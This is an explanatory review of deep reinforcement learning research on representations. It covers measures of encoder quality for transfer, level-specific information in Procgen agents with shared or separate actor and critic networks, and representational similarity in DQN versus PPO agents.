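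**Non-interference** concerns the learning process. After every 64 training steps, the researchers checked how much the squared error of the value estimates had risen or fallen across the 1,000 transitions. Interference is high if training on some observations makes the estimates for others worse:

non-interference = 1 − interference / largest interference of any representation

The interference figure uses only the worst tenth of these checks, so it reflects the occasions when learning did the most damage.

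### A worked example

Suppose an encoder has two features and the data contain three observations, A, B and C. Their representations are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and their values are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5.

| Pair | Difference in value | Distance | Slope | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.4 | 1.41 | 0.28 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| B and C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Average | | | 0.23 | 0.47 |

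The average slope is about 0.23. Complexity reduction would be 0.77 if the largest slope in the study were 1, but 0.54 if the largest slope were 0.5. A representation's complexity reduction therefore depends on which other representations the study included.

Orthogonality is 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53. Two of the six entries are zero, so sparsity is one third. Diversity is about 0.56. B and C raise it because they have the same value but different representations.

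If the agent had learned a value of 0.1 for C instead of 0.5, with the features unchanged, the average slope would more than double, to 0.49, while orthogonality and sparsity would stay the same. Complexity reduction and diversity thus depend on both the encoder and the values that the agent learned for its original goal, so two agents with identical encoders could differ on both measures.

### What the best representations had in common

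The six properties mostly stabilised at about the same time as the agent's return, shortly before the researchers saved the encoder. Longer training would have changed them little, so the choice of when to save probably did not affect the results.

FTA and ReLU encoders differed most in complexity reduction and diversity, and every FTA encoder scored higher than every ReLU encoder on both. Among ReLU encoders, those with low values on either measure clearly transferred worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that FTA transfers well because it naturally produces high values on both.

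Higher scores on complexity reduction, diversity and sparsity went with better transfer among ReLU encoders, but the three best FTA encoders had some of the lowest scores of any FTA encoders on these properties. Miahi found that transfer improved as the average slope fell to about 0.03, then gradually got worse as it fell further. An encoder that makes the original values too easy to compute has probably become specialised to the original goal.

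The best representations avoided the extremes of every property. Wang and colleagues describe them as having high complexity reduction, medium to high dynamics awareness and diversity, and medium orthogonality and sparsity. Miahi, who added one more auxiliary task to the comparison, calls the best encoders' orthogonality "low" instead of medium. Both report that ReLU encoders with orthogonality close to zero transferred badly. However, labels like "medium" and "low" are too loose for a designer to use as targets.

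The patterns for ReLU were also weak. Encoders with nearly the same score on a property often transferred very differently, and sparsity had no clear relationship with transfer. The sparsest encoders in the study were ReLU encoders. Non-interference was high for every representation, so it could not explain differences in transfer. Miahi attributes the high scores to the small maze, where an agent can memorise the values of all 173 cells.

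The six properties are also not independent pieces of evidence. Complexity reduction and diversity were strongly correlated, as might be expected, since both compare differences in value with distances between representations. The comparison between FTA and ReLU has a similar problem, because FTA changes several properties at once and also gives the head more inputs. The large ReLU encoder rules out the number of inputs as the whole explanation, but the effects of the individual properties still can't be separated.

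The measures are more informative about the auxiliary task with five virtual goals, which helped ReLU encoders and harmed FTA encoders. In ReLU encoders, the task increased dynamics awareness and raised orthogonality from near zero to a moderate level, which brought them closer to the profile of the best representations. It moved FTA encoders away from that profile by sharply reducing dynamics awareness and pushing orthogonality towards the high extreme, where encoders tended to transfer poorly.

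This account plausibly explains a result that the scores alone did not, but the researchers developed it after seeing the scores, and they do not know why the task had these effects. A stricter test would measure the properties of new encoders and predict their transfer scores before training any heads.

### Rainbow on three Atari games

Wang and colleagues then applied the same method to Freeway, Space Invaders and Breakout. They trained a Rainbow agent on the default version of each game for 200 million frames and froze its three convolutional layers, which output 3,136 features. They then trained a new head on other versions of the game for 10 million frames. Earlier tests of Rainbow across game versions had transferred the whole network.

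The frozen encoders generally beat learning from scratch, even in versions of Freeway with heavy traffic, where copying the convolutional layers alone had not helped DQN in the earlier experiments. Rainbow is a stronger agent than DQN and trained for four times as long, so either difference could explain the different results. With a frozen random encoder, the agent usually failed to learn at all.

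The table shows the average slope for the trained encoder and for the same encoder before training.

| Game | Random encoder | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 4.178 | 0.029 |
| Space Invaders | 6.908 | 0.228 |
| Breakout | 6.034 | 0.229 |

Training reduced the slope by a factor of 26 to 144, so complexity reduction rose steeply. Some of the increase may reflect larger features, since doubling every feature halves the slope without adding information. Orthogonality and sparsity also rose considerably, and diversity rose slightly.

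Dynamics awareness rose in Freeway but fell in Breakout and Space Invaders, although it was fairly high in the best maze encoders. Wang and colleagues point out that cars in Freeway move the same way whatever the agent does, while a good player of the other two games gradually clears the screen. In those two games, a useful encoder may treat most moments of a well-played game as similar, even moments far apart. They conclude that high dynamics awareness is probably useful only in some environments.

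The Atari test is much weaker evidence about the properties than the maze experiment. It compares one kind of trained encoder with its random starting point, and training changes almost everything about a network. Showing that the properties predict transfer in Atari would require many trained encoders for each game, some of which transfer well and some badly.

### Training encoders to have the properties

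The maze study found correlations, so it could not show that changing a property would change transfer. Miahi tested this by adding the properties to the training objective. One new auxiliary task rewarded dynamics awareness and orthogonality together, by minimising

average of ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖² + β × average of [(φᵢ·φⱼ)² − ‖φᵢ‖² − ‖φⱼ‖²]

The first part pulls together the representations of an observation s and the next one, s′. The second part pushes randomly paired representations towards right angles (orthogonality) and favours large features, because the network could otherwise minimise the whole expression by setting every feature to zero. β sets the balance between the two parts. A second task kept the second part but replaced the first with the average slope, so it encouraged complexity reduction.

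| Encoder | Dynamics awareness and orthogonality | Complexity reduction and orthogonality |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 32 features | Better; stable across near and far goals | Better |
| ReLU, 640 features | Better, but no better than learning from scratch | Worse than a random encoder |
| FTA, 640 features | Better | Much worse |

The first task brought small ReLU encoders up to the level of ATC, one of the best methods in the study. This result is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it does not isolate the effect of any one property because the task also increased sparsity in all three encoders.

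The second task raised complexity reduction to its maximum in all three encoders, but two of them transferred badly, so high complexity reduction is not enough for good transfer. In those two, orthogonality and sparsity also rose to their extremes and dynamics awareness fell. Miahi takes this as evidence that good encoders need a balance of properties, but that view is hard to refute if the right balance is known only after the transfer test.

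Small changes to such a task can also greatly change its results. The successful first task differs from an older one, the Laplacian loss, only in how many steps may separate the two observations that each pulls together. In the same maze, the Laplacian loss gave the worst ReLU encoders, and its results improved greatly when Miahi brought the paired observations closer in time.

Sathish, Goyal and Diddigi (2025) found in *Learning Distinguishable Representations in Deep Q-Networks for Linear Transfer* that separating the representations of different observations helps a linear head. They added a penalty to DQN for positive correlation between the features of different states. This correlation is the overlap used to measure orthogonality, except that each representation's average is subtracted first and the sign is kept. They then froze the network up to its last hidden layer and trained a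 linear head until it met a preset target. The table gives the correlation at the end of DQN training and the average number of episodes the linear head needed. Breakout, Space Invaders and Asterix are simplified versions of the Atari games.

| Task | Correlation, ordinary DQN | Correlation, with penalty | Episodes, ordinary DQN | Episodes, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 0.54 | 0.16 | 4,602 | 2,372 |
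| Mountain Car | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1,672 | 1,125 |
| Breakout | 0.43 | 0.03 | 2,440 | 2,067 |
| Space Invaders | 0.95 | 0.08 | 6,017 | 1,875 |
| Asterix | 0.96 | −0.02 | 29,950 | 4,879 |

The gains were largest in Space Invaders and Asterix, where the penalty also reduced the correlation most. In Asterix, a linear head on ordinary DQN features almost always ran out of time at 30,000 episodes. The differences in Mountain Car and Breakout were small compared with the variation between runs.

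These results suggest that linear heads fail when the encoder makes different states too alike, and that training can prevent this. They don't contradict the maze results, because the tests differ. In the three Atari-style games, the "new task" was the same game from a new random start, so the head did not have to learn a different goal. Sathish and colleagues also compared linear heads with one another, not with a complete network that learned from scratch.

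*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reports a related benefit from penalising overlap between representations in an encoder trained to predict future ones. Without the penalty, the representations of different observations became more alike during training. Even a small penalty gave a statistically significant improvement in returns, although the comparison used only four runs per setting.

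### Sparse representations in later experiments

Meyer, White and Machado (2023), in *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, tested sparse representations with PPO agents in small grid mazes whose layout changed at regular intervals. In most agents, the encoder learned by reconstructing the image, separately from the policy, and kept learning after each change. The table gives the average total reward per layout. In the "door key" maze, the agent has to pick up a key and open a door.

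| Representation | Crossing maze | Door key maze |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained by PPO itself | 28 | 14 |
| Dense | 382 | 866 |
| Sparse (FTA) | 574 | 1,033 |
| Discrete codes, mostly zeros with some ones | 674 | 1,324 |

FTA again did better than dense features, and discrete codes did better still. In another experiment, Meyer and colleagues gave the same codes to a model that predicts what happens next, either as strings of zeros and ones or as ordinary vectors of numbers. Both versions carried the same information, but the model was far more accurate with the zeros and ones, so the form of a representation can matter even when its content does not change. They link their results to the earlier finding that sparse and orthogonal representations transfer well, but they did not separate the effect of sparsity from that of using only zeros and ones.

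However, a sparse representation does not necessarily indicate good learned features. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared Atari agents whose convolutional layers kept their random weights with agents that trained those layers. The agents with random layers had much sparser representations, while the fully trained agents used nearly all of the 64 available units, regardless of the game. In the Rainbow experiment, by contrast, training made the representation sparser. The two studies measured different layers of different agents, so a sparsity figure means little without a comparison from the same layer.

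The six measures have not become a standard set. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) cites the broader idea that a good representation has high capacity, efficiency and robustness, but most of the quality measures it lists are different, such as how many independent directions the features span. It also lists linear probes that predict a state's reward or the action an expert would take there. According to the survey, the accuracy of these probes correlated strongly with how well agents later performed.

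## Procgen agents that encode which training level they are in

Wang and colleagues measured how an encoder arranges its observations, but they did not directly test whether it had memorised particular levels. Later studies of Procgen agents tested this by checking whether the training level on the screen could be identified from the representation. The idea grew out of a finding by Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, that agents often score higher on new levels when the actor and the critic have separate networks.

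### Why estimating values can require level-specific information

Their explanation starts with two levels of Ninja, a Procgen platform game in which the player earns 10 points for reaching a goal that always lies to the right. Both levels start with the character, bombs and platform in equivalent positions, and only the background and wall colours differ. The best action in both is to move right. But a PPO agent finishes the first level in 24 steps and the second in 50, so with a discount factor of 0.999 the starting positions are worth about 9.8 and 9.5 points.

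The character, bombs and platform don't indicate how long the level is, so the critic needs some other cue to estimate both values accurately, such as a black background in the short level and a blue one in the long level. That cue is useless on new levels. If the actor and critic share an encoder, training the critic puts such cues into the shared representation, and the actor may come to depend on them.

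Raileanu and Fergus looked for signs of this in agents' value estimates. When an agent trained on 200 levels played a Ninja level, its estimate rose in nearly a straight line. Hilton and colleagues had seen much the same sign of a memorised step count in CoinRun. The estimates of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not follow a straight line.

They also trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels. As in the earlier experiments, more training levels brought higher scores on new levels, but errors in the value estimates also grew. This is weak evidence for the explanation, because extra levels make values harder to memorise but could also improve generalisation for unrelated reasons.

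### Separate networks for the actor and critic

A stronger test stops the critic from influencing the actor's encoder. Raileanu and Fergus gave each its own network, but the actor then lost a useful training signal, because rewards alone give a noisy indication of which features matter. So they also trained the actor's network to predict the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in the same situation. The advantage depends much less on how many steps remain than the value does.

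The experiments used Procgen's lower-compute protocol, with 200 easy training levels, and the results are averages over 10 runs. The table compares the paper's agent, DAAC, with ordinary PPO in four of the 16 games.

| Game | PPO: training | PPO: new levels | DAAC: training | DAAC: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 9.2 | 3.7 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Plunder | 6.1 | 5.2 | 22.5 | 20.7 |
| CoinRun | 9.4 | 8.6 | 9.8 | 9.2 |
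| CaveFlyer | 6.7 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 4.6 |

Across all the games, DAAC scored 31 per cent higher than PPO on training levels and 62 per cent higher on new ones. The BigFish result fits the explanation well, since the gap between training and new levels shrank from 5.5 points to 2.3. In Plunder the gap grew from 0.9 to 1.8, so most of the improvement there came from learning the game better. In CaveFlyer, DAAC scored lower than PPO on both sets of levels.

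Two other agents help isolate the cause. One kept the separate networks but trained the actor's network to predict values instead of advantages. The other kept a single network and added advantage prediction. DAAC scored higher than both on new levels in most games, which suggests that learning to predict values harms the actor's encoder, although the scores do not show what the encoder contained.

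### Measuring how much a representation reveals about the level

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If an observation comes from one of 200 equally frequent levels, the uncertainty about its level before seeing the representation is ln 200, or 5.30 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A representation that always identifies the level carries all 5.30 nats, while one that leaves every level equally likely carries none.

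A researcher can estimate this quantity by training a classifier to predict the level from the representation. The classifier outputs a probability for each of the 200 levels, and the estimate is

information ≈ ln 200 + average of ln p(correct level)

For example, if the classifier always gives the correct level a probability of 0.5, the estimate is 5.30 − 0.69 = 4.61 nats. The estimate tends to be too low because a simple classifier can miss information that is present in a more complicated form.

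Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *How the Level Sampling Process Impacts Zero-Shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied this method to PPO agents whose actor and critic share an encoder. Their probe, a linear classifier on the last shared layer, predicted the training level from the representation of a single image. Random guessing would have been right 0.5 per cent of the time.

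They compared three ways of choosing the next training level. Uniform sampling gives every level the same chance. A second scheme favours levels where the critic's value estimates are least accurate, and a third favours levels that are hard for the classifier to identify. They expected the second scheme to reduce level information because a critic can predict the values of its training levels perfectly only if it can tell the levels apart. Once the critic predicts a level's values well, the agent plays that level less often.

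The published version, *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024), reports slightly different accuracies. The table lists both sets of accuracies and shows the published scores as a percentage of the uniform agents' score on new levels.

| Levels favoured in training | Level identified, 2023 (%) | Level identified, 2024 (%) | Training score | Score on new levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
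| None (uniform) | 49 | 49 | 153 | 100 | 53 |
| Inaccurate value estimates | 34 | 35 | 170 | 130 | 40 |
| Hard to identify | 23 | 19 | 113 | 97 | 16 |

The accuracies rank in the same order as the gaps. Across all games and sampling schemes, the correlation between the estimated information and the gap was 0.6. Even the lowest accuracy is about 40 times what guessing would give.

### From accuracy to information

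Accuracy alone sets a minimum on the mutual information, through a result called Fano's inequality. For K equally frequent levels and an error rate e,

information ≥ ln K − h(e) − e ln(K − 1)

where h(e) = −e ln e − (1 − e) ln(1 − e) is the uncertainty about whether the classifier is right. An accuracy of 49 per cent means an error rate of 0.51, so the minimum is 5.30 − 0.69 − 2.70, or about 1.9 nats. That is equivalent to narrowing 200 levels down to about 30.

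| Levels favoured in training | Minimum from 2023 accuracy | Minimum from 2024 accuracy | Classifier-based estimate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (uniform) | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.31 |
| Inaccurate value estimates | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.61 |
| Hard to identify | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.00 |

The estimates are higher than the minimums because a wrong answer can still be informative. A classifier that gives the correct level a probability of 0.3 and another level 0.4 counts as wrong, but it has ruled out most of the 200 levels. The assumption that all levels appear equally often is only approximately true. Garcin and colleagues sampled levels uniformly when they tested the classifier, but long episodes supply more images than short ones.

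### A limit on the gap, and what it assumes

The theoretical reason to expect a link comes from Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that, on average over possible training sets,

gap ≤ √(2D² × I / N)

where N is the number of training levels and I is the mutual information between the set of training levels and the learned policy. The result assumes that the levels are independent samples from one distribution and that every value lies between −D/2 and D/2. It adapts a theorem from supervised learning, in which I measures how sensitive a learner's output is to its data set, as *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning and Applications* (2020) explains.

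Garcin and colleagues use the same formula, but their I is the information that the representation carries about the current level. The two quantities can differ greatly. For example, if an agent's network has random weights that never change, a classifier might still identify many mazes from the network's activations, because each maze looks different. But the weights don't depend on which mazes the experimenter chose for training, so the policy carries no information about the training set and its expected gap is zero.

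Their results for individual games show that the substitution matters. Returns in CoinRun lie between 0 and 10, so D is 20. With 200 levels and an estimate of 2.29 nats, the formula limits the gap to about 3.0 points, and the measured gap was 0.8. Heist has the same range of returns and an estimate of 3.68 nats, which gives a limit of about 3.8. But the agents scored 8.0 on training levels and 2.9 on new ones, a gap of 5.1. Even if the level could be identified perfectly, the limit would rise only to 4.6.

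The Heist result is a reason not to treat the classifier's estimate as a guaranteed limit on overfitting, even though discounting would make the measured gap somewhat smaller and the theorem allows individual training sets to exceed the average. The correlation with the gap is an experimental finding and must be judged on the experimental evidence alone, without support from the theorem.

Bertran and colleagues also looked for level-specific behaviour in CoinRun. They compared it to speed-running, in which a player who has memorised a level takes a running jump knowing that the landing point is safe. On training levels that both agents completed, an agent trained on 500 levels finished an average of 4.65 steps sooner than one trained on unlimited levels, although the difference varied widely between levels. The agent trained on 500 levels averaged 9.74 points on those levels but only 7.47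 on new ones.

They then divided the 500 levels into subsets, trained a separate policy head for each, and averaged the heads to choose actions. A shortcut that works in only one subset has less influence on the average. The score on new levels rose to 8.23, compared with 7.99 for the best of the standard remedies they tried.

### What separate actors and critics encode

If predicting values requires level-specific information and choosing actions does not, giving the actor and critic separate networks should move that information into the critic. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) tested this prediction on Procgen. It estimated mutual information with a nearest-neighbour method, which checks, for example, whether observations with similar representations tend to come from the same level. Its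 figures are therefore not comparable with the classifier's.

The table shows how each PPO representation differed from the one in a shared network.

| Information in the representation | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level it is | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the situation | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one observation to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

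The first row confirms the prediction. The paper's assembly-line example helps explain the rest. An agent inspects parts and accepts or rejects each one. An optimal actor needs only two internal states, one for good parts and one for defective parts. The critic needs to represent how many parts are left, because each one is a chance to earn more reward. Neither could do its job using only the other's representation.

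Separate networks have about twice as many parameters in total as a shared network, so Garcin and colleagues also compared networks of different sizes. Separate networks still scored higher than a shared network with four times as many parameters, which rules out size as the explanation.

These agents did better than shared PPO, even though the actor had no advantage prediction or other extra training signal. Raileanu and Fergus had argued that simply separating the actor and critic fails, citing earlier experiments where such agents learned very little. The training schedule may explain the difference. The 2025 agents updated the critic nine times as often as the actor on each batch of data, a ratio that Raileanu and Fergus had found worked best for DAAC.

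### How the critic affects exploration

Surprisingly, the table shows that the separate actor carried 37 per cent more information about values than the shared encoder, although the actor was not trained to predict them. The critic could still influence the actor, because PPO uses the critic's estimates to determine which actions turned out well.

Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. The actor's encoder might have become better at extracting value information from each image, or the critic's estimates might have led the agent to situations whose images contain more of it. To tell these apart, they divided the value information in the actor's representation by the amount available in the observations. The share was 89.3 per cent in shared PPO and 90.1 per cent in separate PPO, so the encoder was hardly any better at extracting value information, and the images contained more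 of it.

The critic therefore affects exploration, often harmfully. When the researchers trained the critic with MICo, an extra objective that ties distances between representations to differences in value, the agent collected more value-related data but scored lower. The result also makes any measure of representations harder to interpret, because an encoder can appear to have learned something new when only the agent's route through the game has changed. Level information is less affected, because the agent does not choose which level it plays.

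### Measures that did not follow performance

Some theories hold that a good representation should be Markov, meaning it keeps everything about the present that helps to predict what happens next. Garcin and colleagues proved that a representation has this property if it fully preserves information about which action led from one observation to the next and about whether two observations are consecutive. They measured both kinds of information and found no significant correlation between their sum and performance.

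In PPO agents with separate actor and critic networks, the actor lost almost all information about whether observations were consecutive, while scores improved. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found medium to high dynamics awareness, a related property, in their best maze encoders. Those were DQN agents, which choose actions from value estimates, so a property that helps estimate values can look useful in them even if it doesn't help a separate actor.

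### Does encoding the level cause overfitting?

The strongest evidence that level information helps cause the generalisation gap comes from BigFish, in which the player is a fish that eats smaller fish. When Garcin and colleagues favoured levels with inaccurate value estimates, the estimated level information fell from 4.33 to 1.74 nats. The gap shrank from 6.3 points to 2.1, and the score on new levels rose from 4.2 to 11.5. They suggest that some backgrounds identify a level, so an agent can recognise it and anticipate where fish will appear, which would help in training but fail on new levels.

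In five other games (Heist, Jumper, Leaper, Maze and Dodgeball), the same scheme increased the estimated level information. The generalisation gap changed by no more than 0.4 points in any of them, which suggests that level information does not always cause overfitting. The average score on new levels rose in all five, though some of the increases were small.

Maze shows why level information can be harmless. The agent sees the whole layout, every layout is different, and a good player needs to know where the walls are. A representation that contains the walls therefore identifies the level, whether the agent has learned to find routes or has memorised them. Even a perfect actor can retain some level information. In the assembly-line example, if one level has more defective parts than another, the "reject" state occurs more often there, so it is a slight clue to the level.

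The smaller gap under the scheme that favoured hard-to-identify levels is also weak evidence of better generalisation. The gap fell from 53 to 16 because training scores collapsed, while scores on new levels did not improve.

A small gap was equally misleading when the researchers generated extra levels for a grid world. Agents trained with three methods that generated levels freely had gaps close to zero, but they averaged only 0.24 to 0.38 on new levels because they had learned to solve a different kind of level. Agents trained on the original levels alone averaged 0.67, and generating extra levels that resembled the originals raised the score to 0.82.

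The 2025 experiments include more cases where researchers changed the training method and measured both the actor's representation and the agent's performance. The observations contain information about the level, and the table shows how much of it the actor's representation retained.

| Change in training | Level information retained (%) | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| PPO: shared to separate networks | 65.2 to 52.3 | Better |
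| Separate PPO: MICo added to the actor | 52.3 to 84.7 | Usually worse |
| Separate PPO: data augmentation added | 52.3 to 54.3 | Better |
| Separate PPG: advantage prediction added | 75.5 to 63.3 | No noticeable change |
| Separate PPO to separate PPG | 52.3 to 75.5 | Better |

The first two rows fit a causal account, but the other three do not. PPG periodically trains the actor's network to predict values, using much larger batches of data than PPO, and it retained far more level information while performing better. Garcin and colleagues found that the extra training updates accounted for most of the increase in level information, whereas performance improved only with large, varied batches. They conclude that the actor benefits from information that holds across levels. In their analysis, what a representation Z encodes about a quantity Y, such as the value, has two parts:

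I(Z; Y) = I(Z; Y | L) + [I(Z; L) − I(Z; L | Y)]

The first term is the information Z gives about Y when the level L is known. The bracketed part is specific to the level. PPG can therefore add useful value information and level-specific information at the same time, and the total amount of level information does not show which of the two matters more for the agent's actions.

Raileanu and Fergus tried to remove one kind of level-specific information directly. They trained a second network to tell which of two observations came earlier in an episode, and trained the actor's encoder to prevent this, so that the encoder could not record how many steps remained. When the networks were already separate, this raised the average score on new levels only from 162.3 to 163.7, relative to 100 for PPO, which is well within the variation between runs.

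These results give reason to suspect overfitting when an agent's representation contains a lot of information about which level it is in, particularly when that information comes from features that do not matter to the task, such as backgrounds. They do not show that level information is the usual cause of overfitting. A more direct test would be to delete the directions that the classifier uses from a trained agent's representation, as Hilton and colleagues removed the buzzsaw feature. If the agent relies on recognising its training levels, its score on them should fall towards its score on new levels, which should barely change. In Maze, however, the deletion would probably also remove information about the walls, which the agent needs on every level.

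## DQN and PPO in one labyrinth: equal scores, different representations

The agents in the Procgen experiments usually differed in their scores as well as their representations, so a difference in representation could reflect better or worse play. Halvagal, Lee and Chung avoided this problem in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) by comparing two agents that had solved the same maze. They trained one network with DQN and the other with PPO, using the same encoder design, and then checked which maze positions each network represented similarly.

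### Mirror images and shared actions

Two positions can be equivalent in more than one sense. Halvagal and colleagues illustrate this with a four-cell grid, where the agent can move up, down, left or right and earns a reward for reaching the top-right cell. The table shows the best move from each cell and its value if the reward is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9.

| | Left column | Right column |
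|---|---|---|
| Top row | Right (value 1) | Goal |
| Bottom row | Up or right (value 0.9) | Up (value 1) |

The grid is symmetric about the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right. Reflecting it swaps the top-left cell with the bottom-right one, up with right, and down with left. Moving right from the top-left cell therefore matches moving up from the bottom-right cell, and both moves reach the goal.

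Formally, a symmetry g of the task satisfies

P(s, a, s′) = P(g(s), g(a), g(s′))

r(s, a) = r(g(s), g(a))

for all states s and s′ and all actions a. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and r(s, a) is the reward. Merging the two matching cells gives a smaller task with three states. The mapping from the original task to the smaller one is an MDP homomorphism (MDP stands for Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of such a task). The original grid has 16 action values to learn, one for each move from each cell, and the smaller task has 8.

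Bisimulation, an older way of merging states, requires each action to have an equivalent effect in both states. It cannot merge these two cells, because moving up from the top-left cell hits a wall. In *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Ravindran and Barto (2001) allowed the actions to change along with the states. They proved that matching pairs of states and actions have the same optimal value, and that an optimal policy for the smaller task translates back into an optimal policy for the original.

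States can also be equivalent in the weaker sense of having the same best action. Moving up is a best move from both cells in the bottom row, although one is two steps from the goal and the other is one. An agent that learns values has a reason to represent the mirror-image cells alike, since both have a value of 1, whereas an agent that only learns which action to take has more reason to represent cells with the same best action alike.

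### How to compare two representations

The activations of two networks cannot be compared number by number, because a feature in one network has no fixed counterpart in the other. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, avoids this problem by first comparing states within each network. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes a representation by a table of distances between the responses to different stimuli. The table shows which differences between stimuli are most pronounced in the representation, and tables from different networks can be compared.

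Halvagal and colleagues used similarities instead of distances. They recorded a layer's activations for every state, subtracted the average over all states, and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair:

similarity = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Wang and colleagues used nearly the same fraction to measure orthogonality, one of their six general properties. Here the fraction keeps its sign, so it falls to −1 if two representations point in opposite directions.

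For example, suppose a network has two features and represents the bottom-left cell as (1, 1), the bottom-right cell as (6, 5) and the top-left cell as (5, 6). The average of these three cells, excluding the goal, is (4, 4), and subtracting it from each gives (−3, −3), (2, 1) and (1, 2).

| Pair of cells | Relation | Similarity before subtracting the average | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|
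| Bottom right and top left | Mirror images | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Bottom left and bottom right | Up is best in both | 1.00 | −0.95 |
| Bottom left and top left | Right is best in both | 1.00 | −0.95 |
| Average of all pairs | | 0.99 | −0.37 |

Before the subtraction, the two members of every pair look almost identical because the representations have a large part in common. Afterwards, the mirror-image pair is far more similar than average, and the pairs that share a best action are less similar than average.

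The last step is to average the similarities separately over symmetric pairs, pairs with the same best action, and all pairs. The researchers repeated the calculation on the networks as they were before training, to check that any pattern came from learning and not from the images.

### The result in the labyrinth

The labyrinth copies one that neuroscientists built to study how mice navigate. An agent makes six successive two-way choices to reach the goal, where it earns a reward of 1. Each agent received an overhead view of the maze and processed it with an encoder that had two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers of 128 units. The DQN agent trained for 10,000 episodes and the PPO agent for 4 million steps, and by then both solved the maze consistently.

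In the DQN network, symmetric states had similar representations, while the representations of states with the same best action were not much more alike than average. The PPO network showed the opposite pattern. DQN's pattern appeared in the fully connected layers and was stronger deeper in the maze, where most of the states are. PPO's pattern appeared at all depths and continued into the actor and the critic.

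This pair of networks proves that two agents can solve the same task and still represent it differently, so a score alone is not enough to tell how a network organises what it has learned. The pair does not prove that the two encoders contain different information, partly because symmetries in the inputs can change representational similarities without changing what a network can compute (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026, *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*).

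The result also does not show that DQN discovered the symmetry itself. Halvagal and colleagues acknowledge that in this maze, grouping states by value coincides with grouping them by symmetry. An encoder that mainly recorded distance to the goal could therefore produce the same pattern. Telling these two explanations apart would require a maze with many states that have equal values but are not symmetric.

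PPO also learns values, but its critic's estimates were less accurate than DQN's. The actor and critic shared an encoder, and Halvagal and colleagues conclude that the actor's training shaped this encoder more than the critic's did. In Procgen, actors and critics with separate networks encoded different information, so a critic with its own encoder might learn representations more like DQN's in the labyrinth.

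### Checking the overlap and the method of collecting data

The comparison would mean little if the two groupings contained mostly the same pairs of states, but in the labyrinth they don't. Of all pairs, 2.4 per cent are symmetric and 30 per cent have the same best action. Of the symmetric pairs, 62 per cent also have the same best action, but only 5 per cent of the pairs with the same best action are symmetric.

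Too few of the 300 pairs are symmetric for symmetry to explain why PPO represents states with the same best action similarly. But the counts also suggest that the best action is not the whole explanation. Symmetric pairs share a best action about twice as often as pairs in general. If PPO's similarities depended only on the best action, symmetric pairs should have exceeded the average similarity by nearly half as much as same-action pairs did, but their similarity was close to average.

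DQN and PPO also differ in their training data: DQN stores old experience and keeps learning from it, while PPO learns only from the recent behaviour of its current policy. To find out whether this caused the difference in representations, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent with Deep SARSA, which collects data as PPO does but learns action values as DQN does. They trained this agent, and retrained DQN and PPO, in a smaller labyrinth with four levels of choices.

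The SARSA agent's representations resembled DQN's, with high similarity between symmetric states. This supports the view that the pattern comes more from learning values than from how the agent collects data. However, SARSA needed extra rewards based on distance to the goal, and the paper mentions them only for that agent. Symmetric states are equally far from the goal, so these rewards may have strengthened the pattern.

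In both DQN and PPO, similarity first rose between all kinds of states, then stayed high mainly between the states that each method typically groups together. These patterns appeared before the agents reached their best performance, so measuring representations during training could reveal a difference between agents before their final scores are known. The timing does not show that the patterns caused the improvement.

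### Weaker patterns in Cartpole and Pong

The labyrinth is unusual in having an exact list of symmetric states. For Cartpole and Pong, the researchers used mirror images instead, swapping left and right in Cartpole and top and bottom in Pong. They also had no perfect policy for either task, so they grouped states by the action the trained agent chose.

| Task | Agent | Symmetric or mirrored states | States with the same action |
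|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | DQN | Much more similar than average | Close to average |
| Labyrinth | PPO | Close to average | Much more similar than average |
| Cartpole | DQN | More similar than average | Much more similar than average |
| Cartpole | PPO | No more similar than average | Much more similar than average |
| Pong | DQN | Slightly more similar than average | No more similar than average |
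| Pong | PPO | No more similar than average | More similar, mainly in later layers |

In Cartpole, both agents had similar representations for states with the same action, so DQN and PPO differed only in how they represented mirrored states. In Pong, DQN's representations of mirrored states were only weakly similar. Halvagal and colleagues suggest that the small filters of convolutional layers may be poorly suited to a symmetry that spans the whole screen. A full homomorphism would also match states that are not mirror images.

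Other research gives reason to doubt that DQN generally produces the more reusable representation. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much a training update on one state changed a network's predictions for other states. In Atari games with frequent rewards, DQN's updates became increasingly specific to single states, and its predictions generalised less between states than those of an untrained network.

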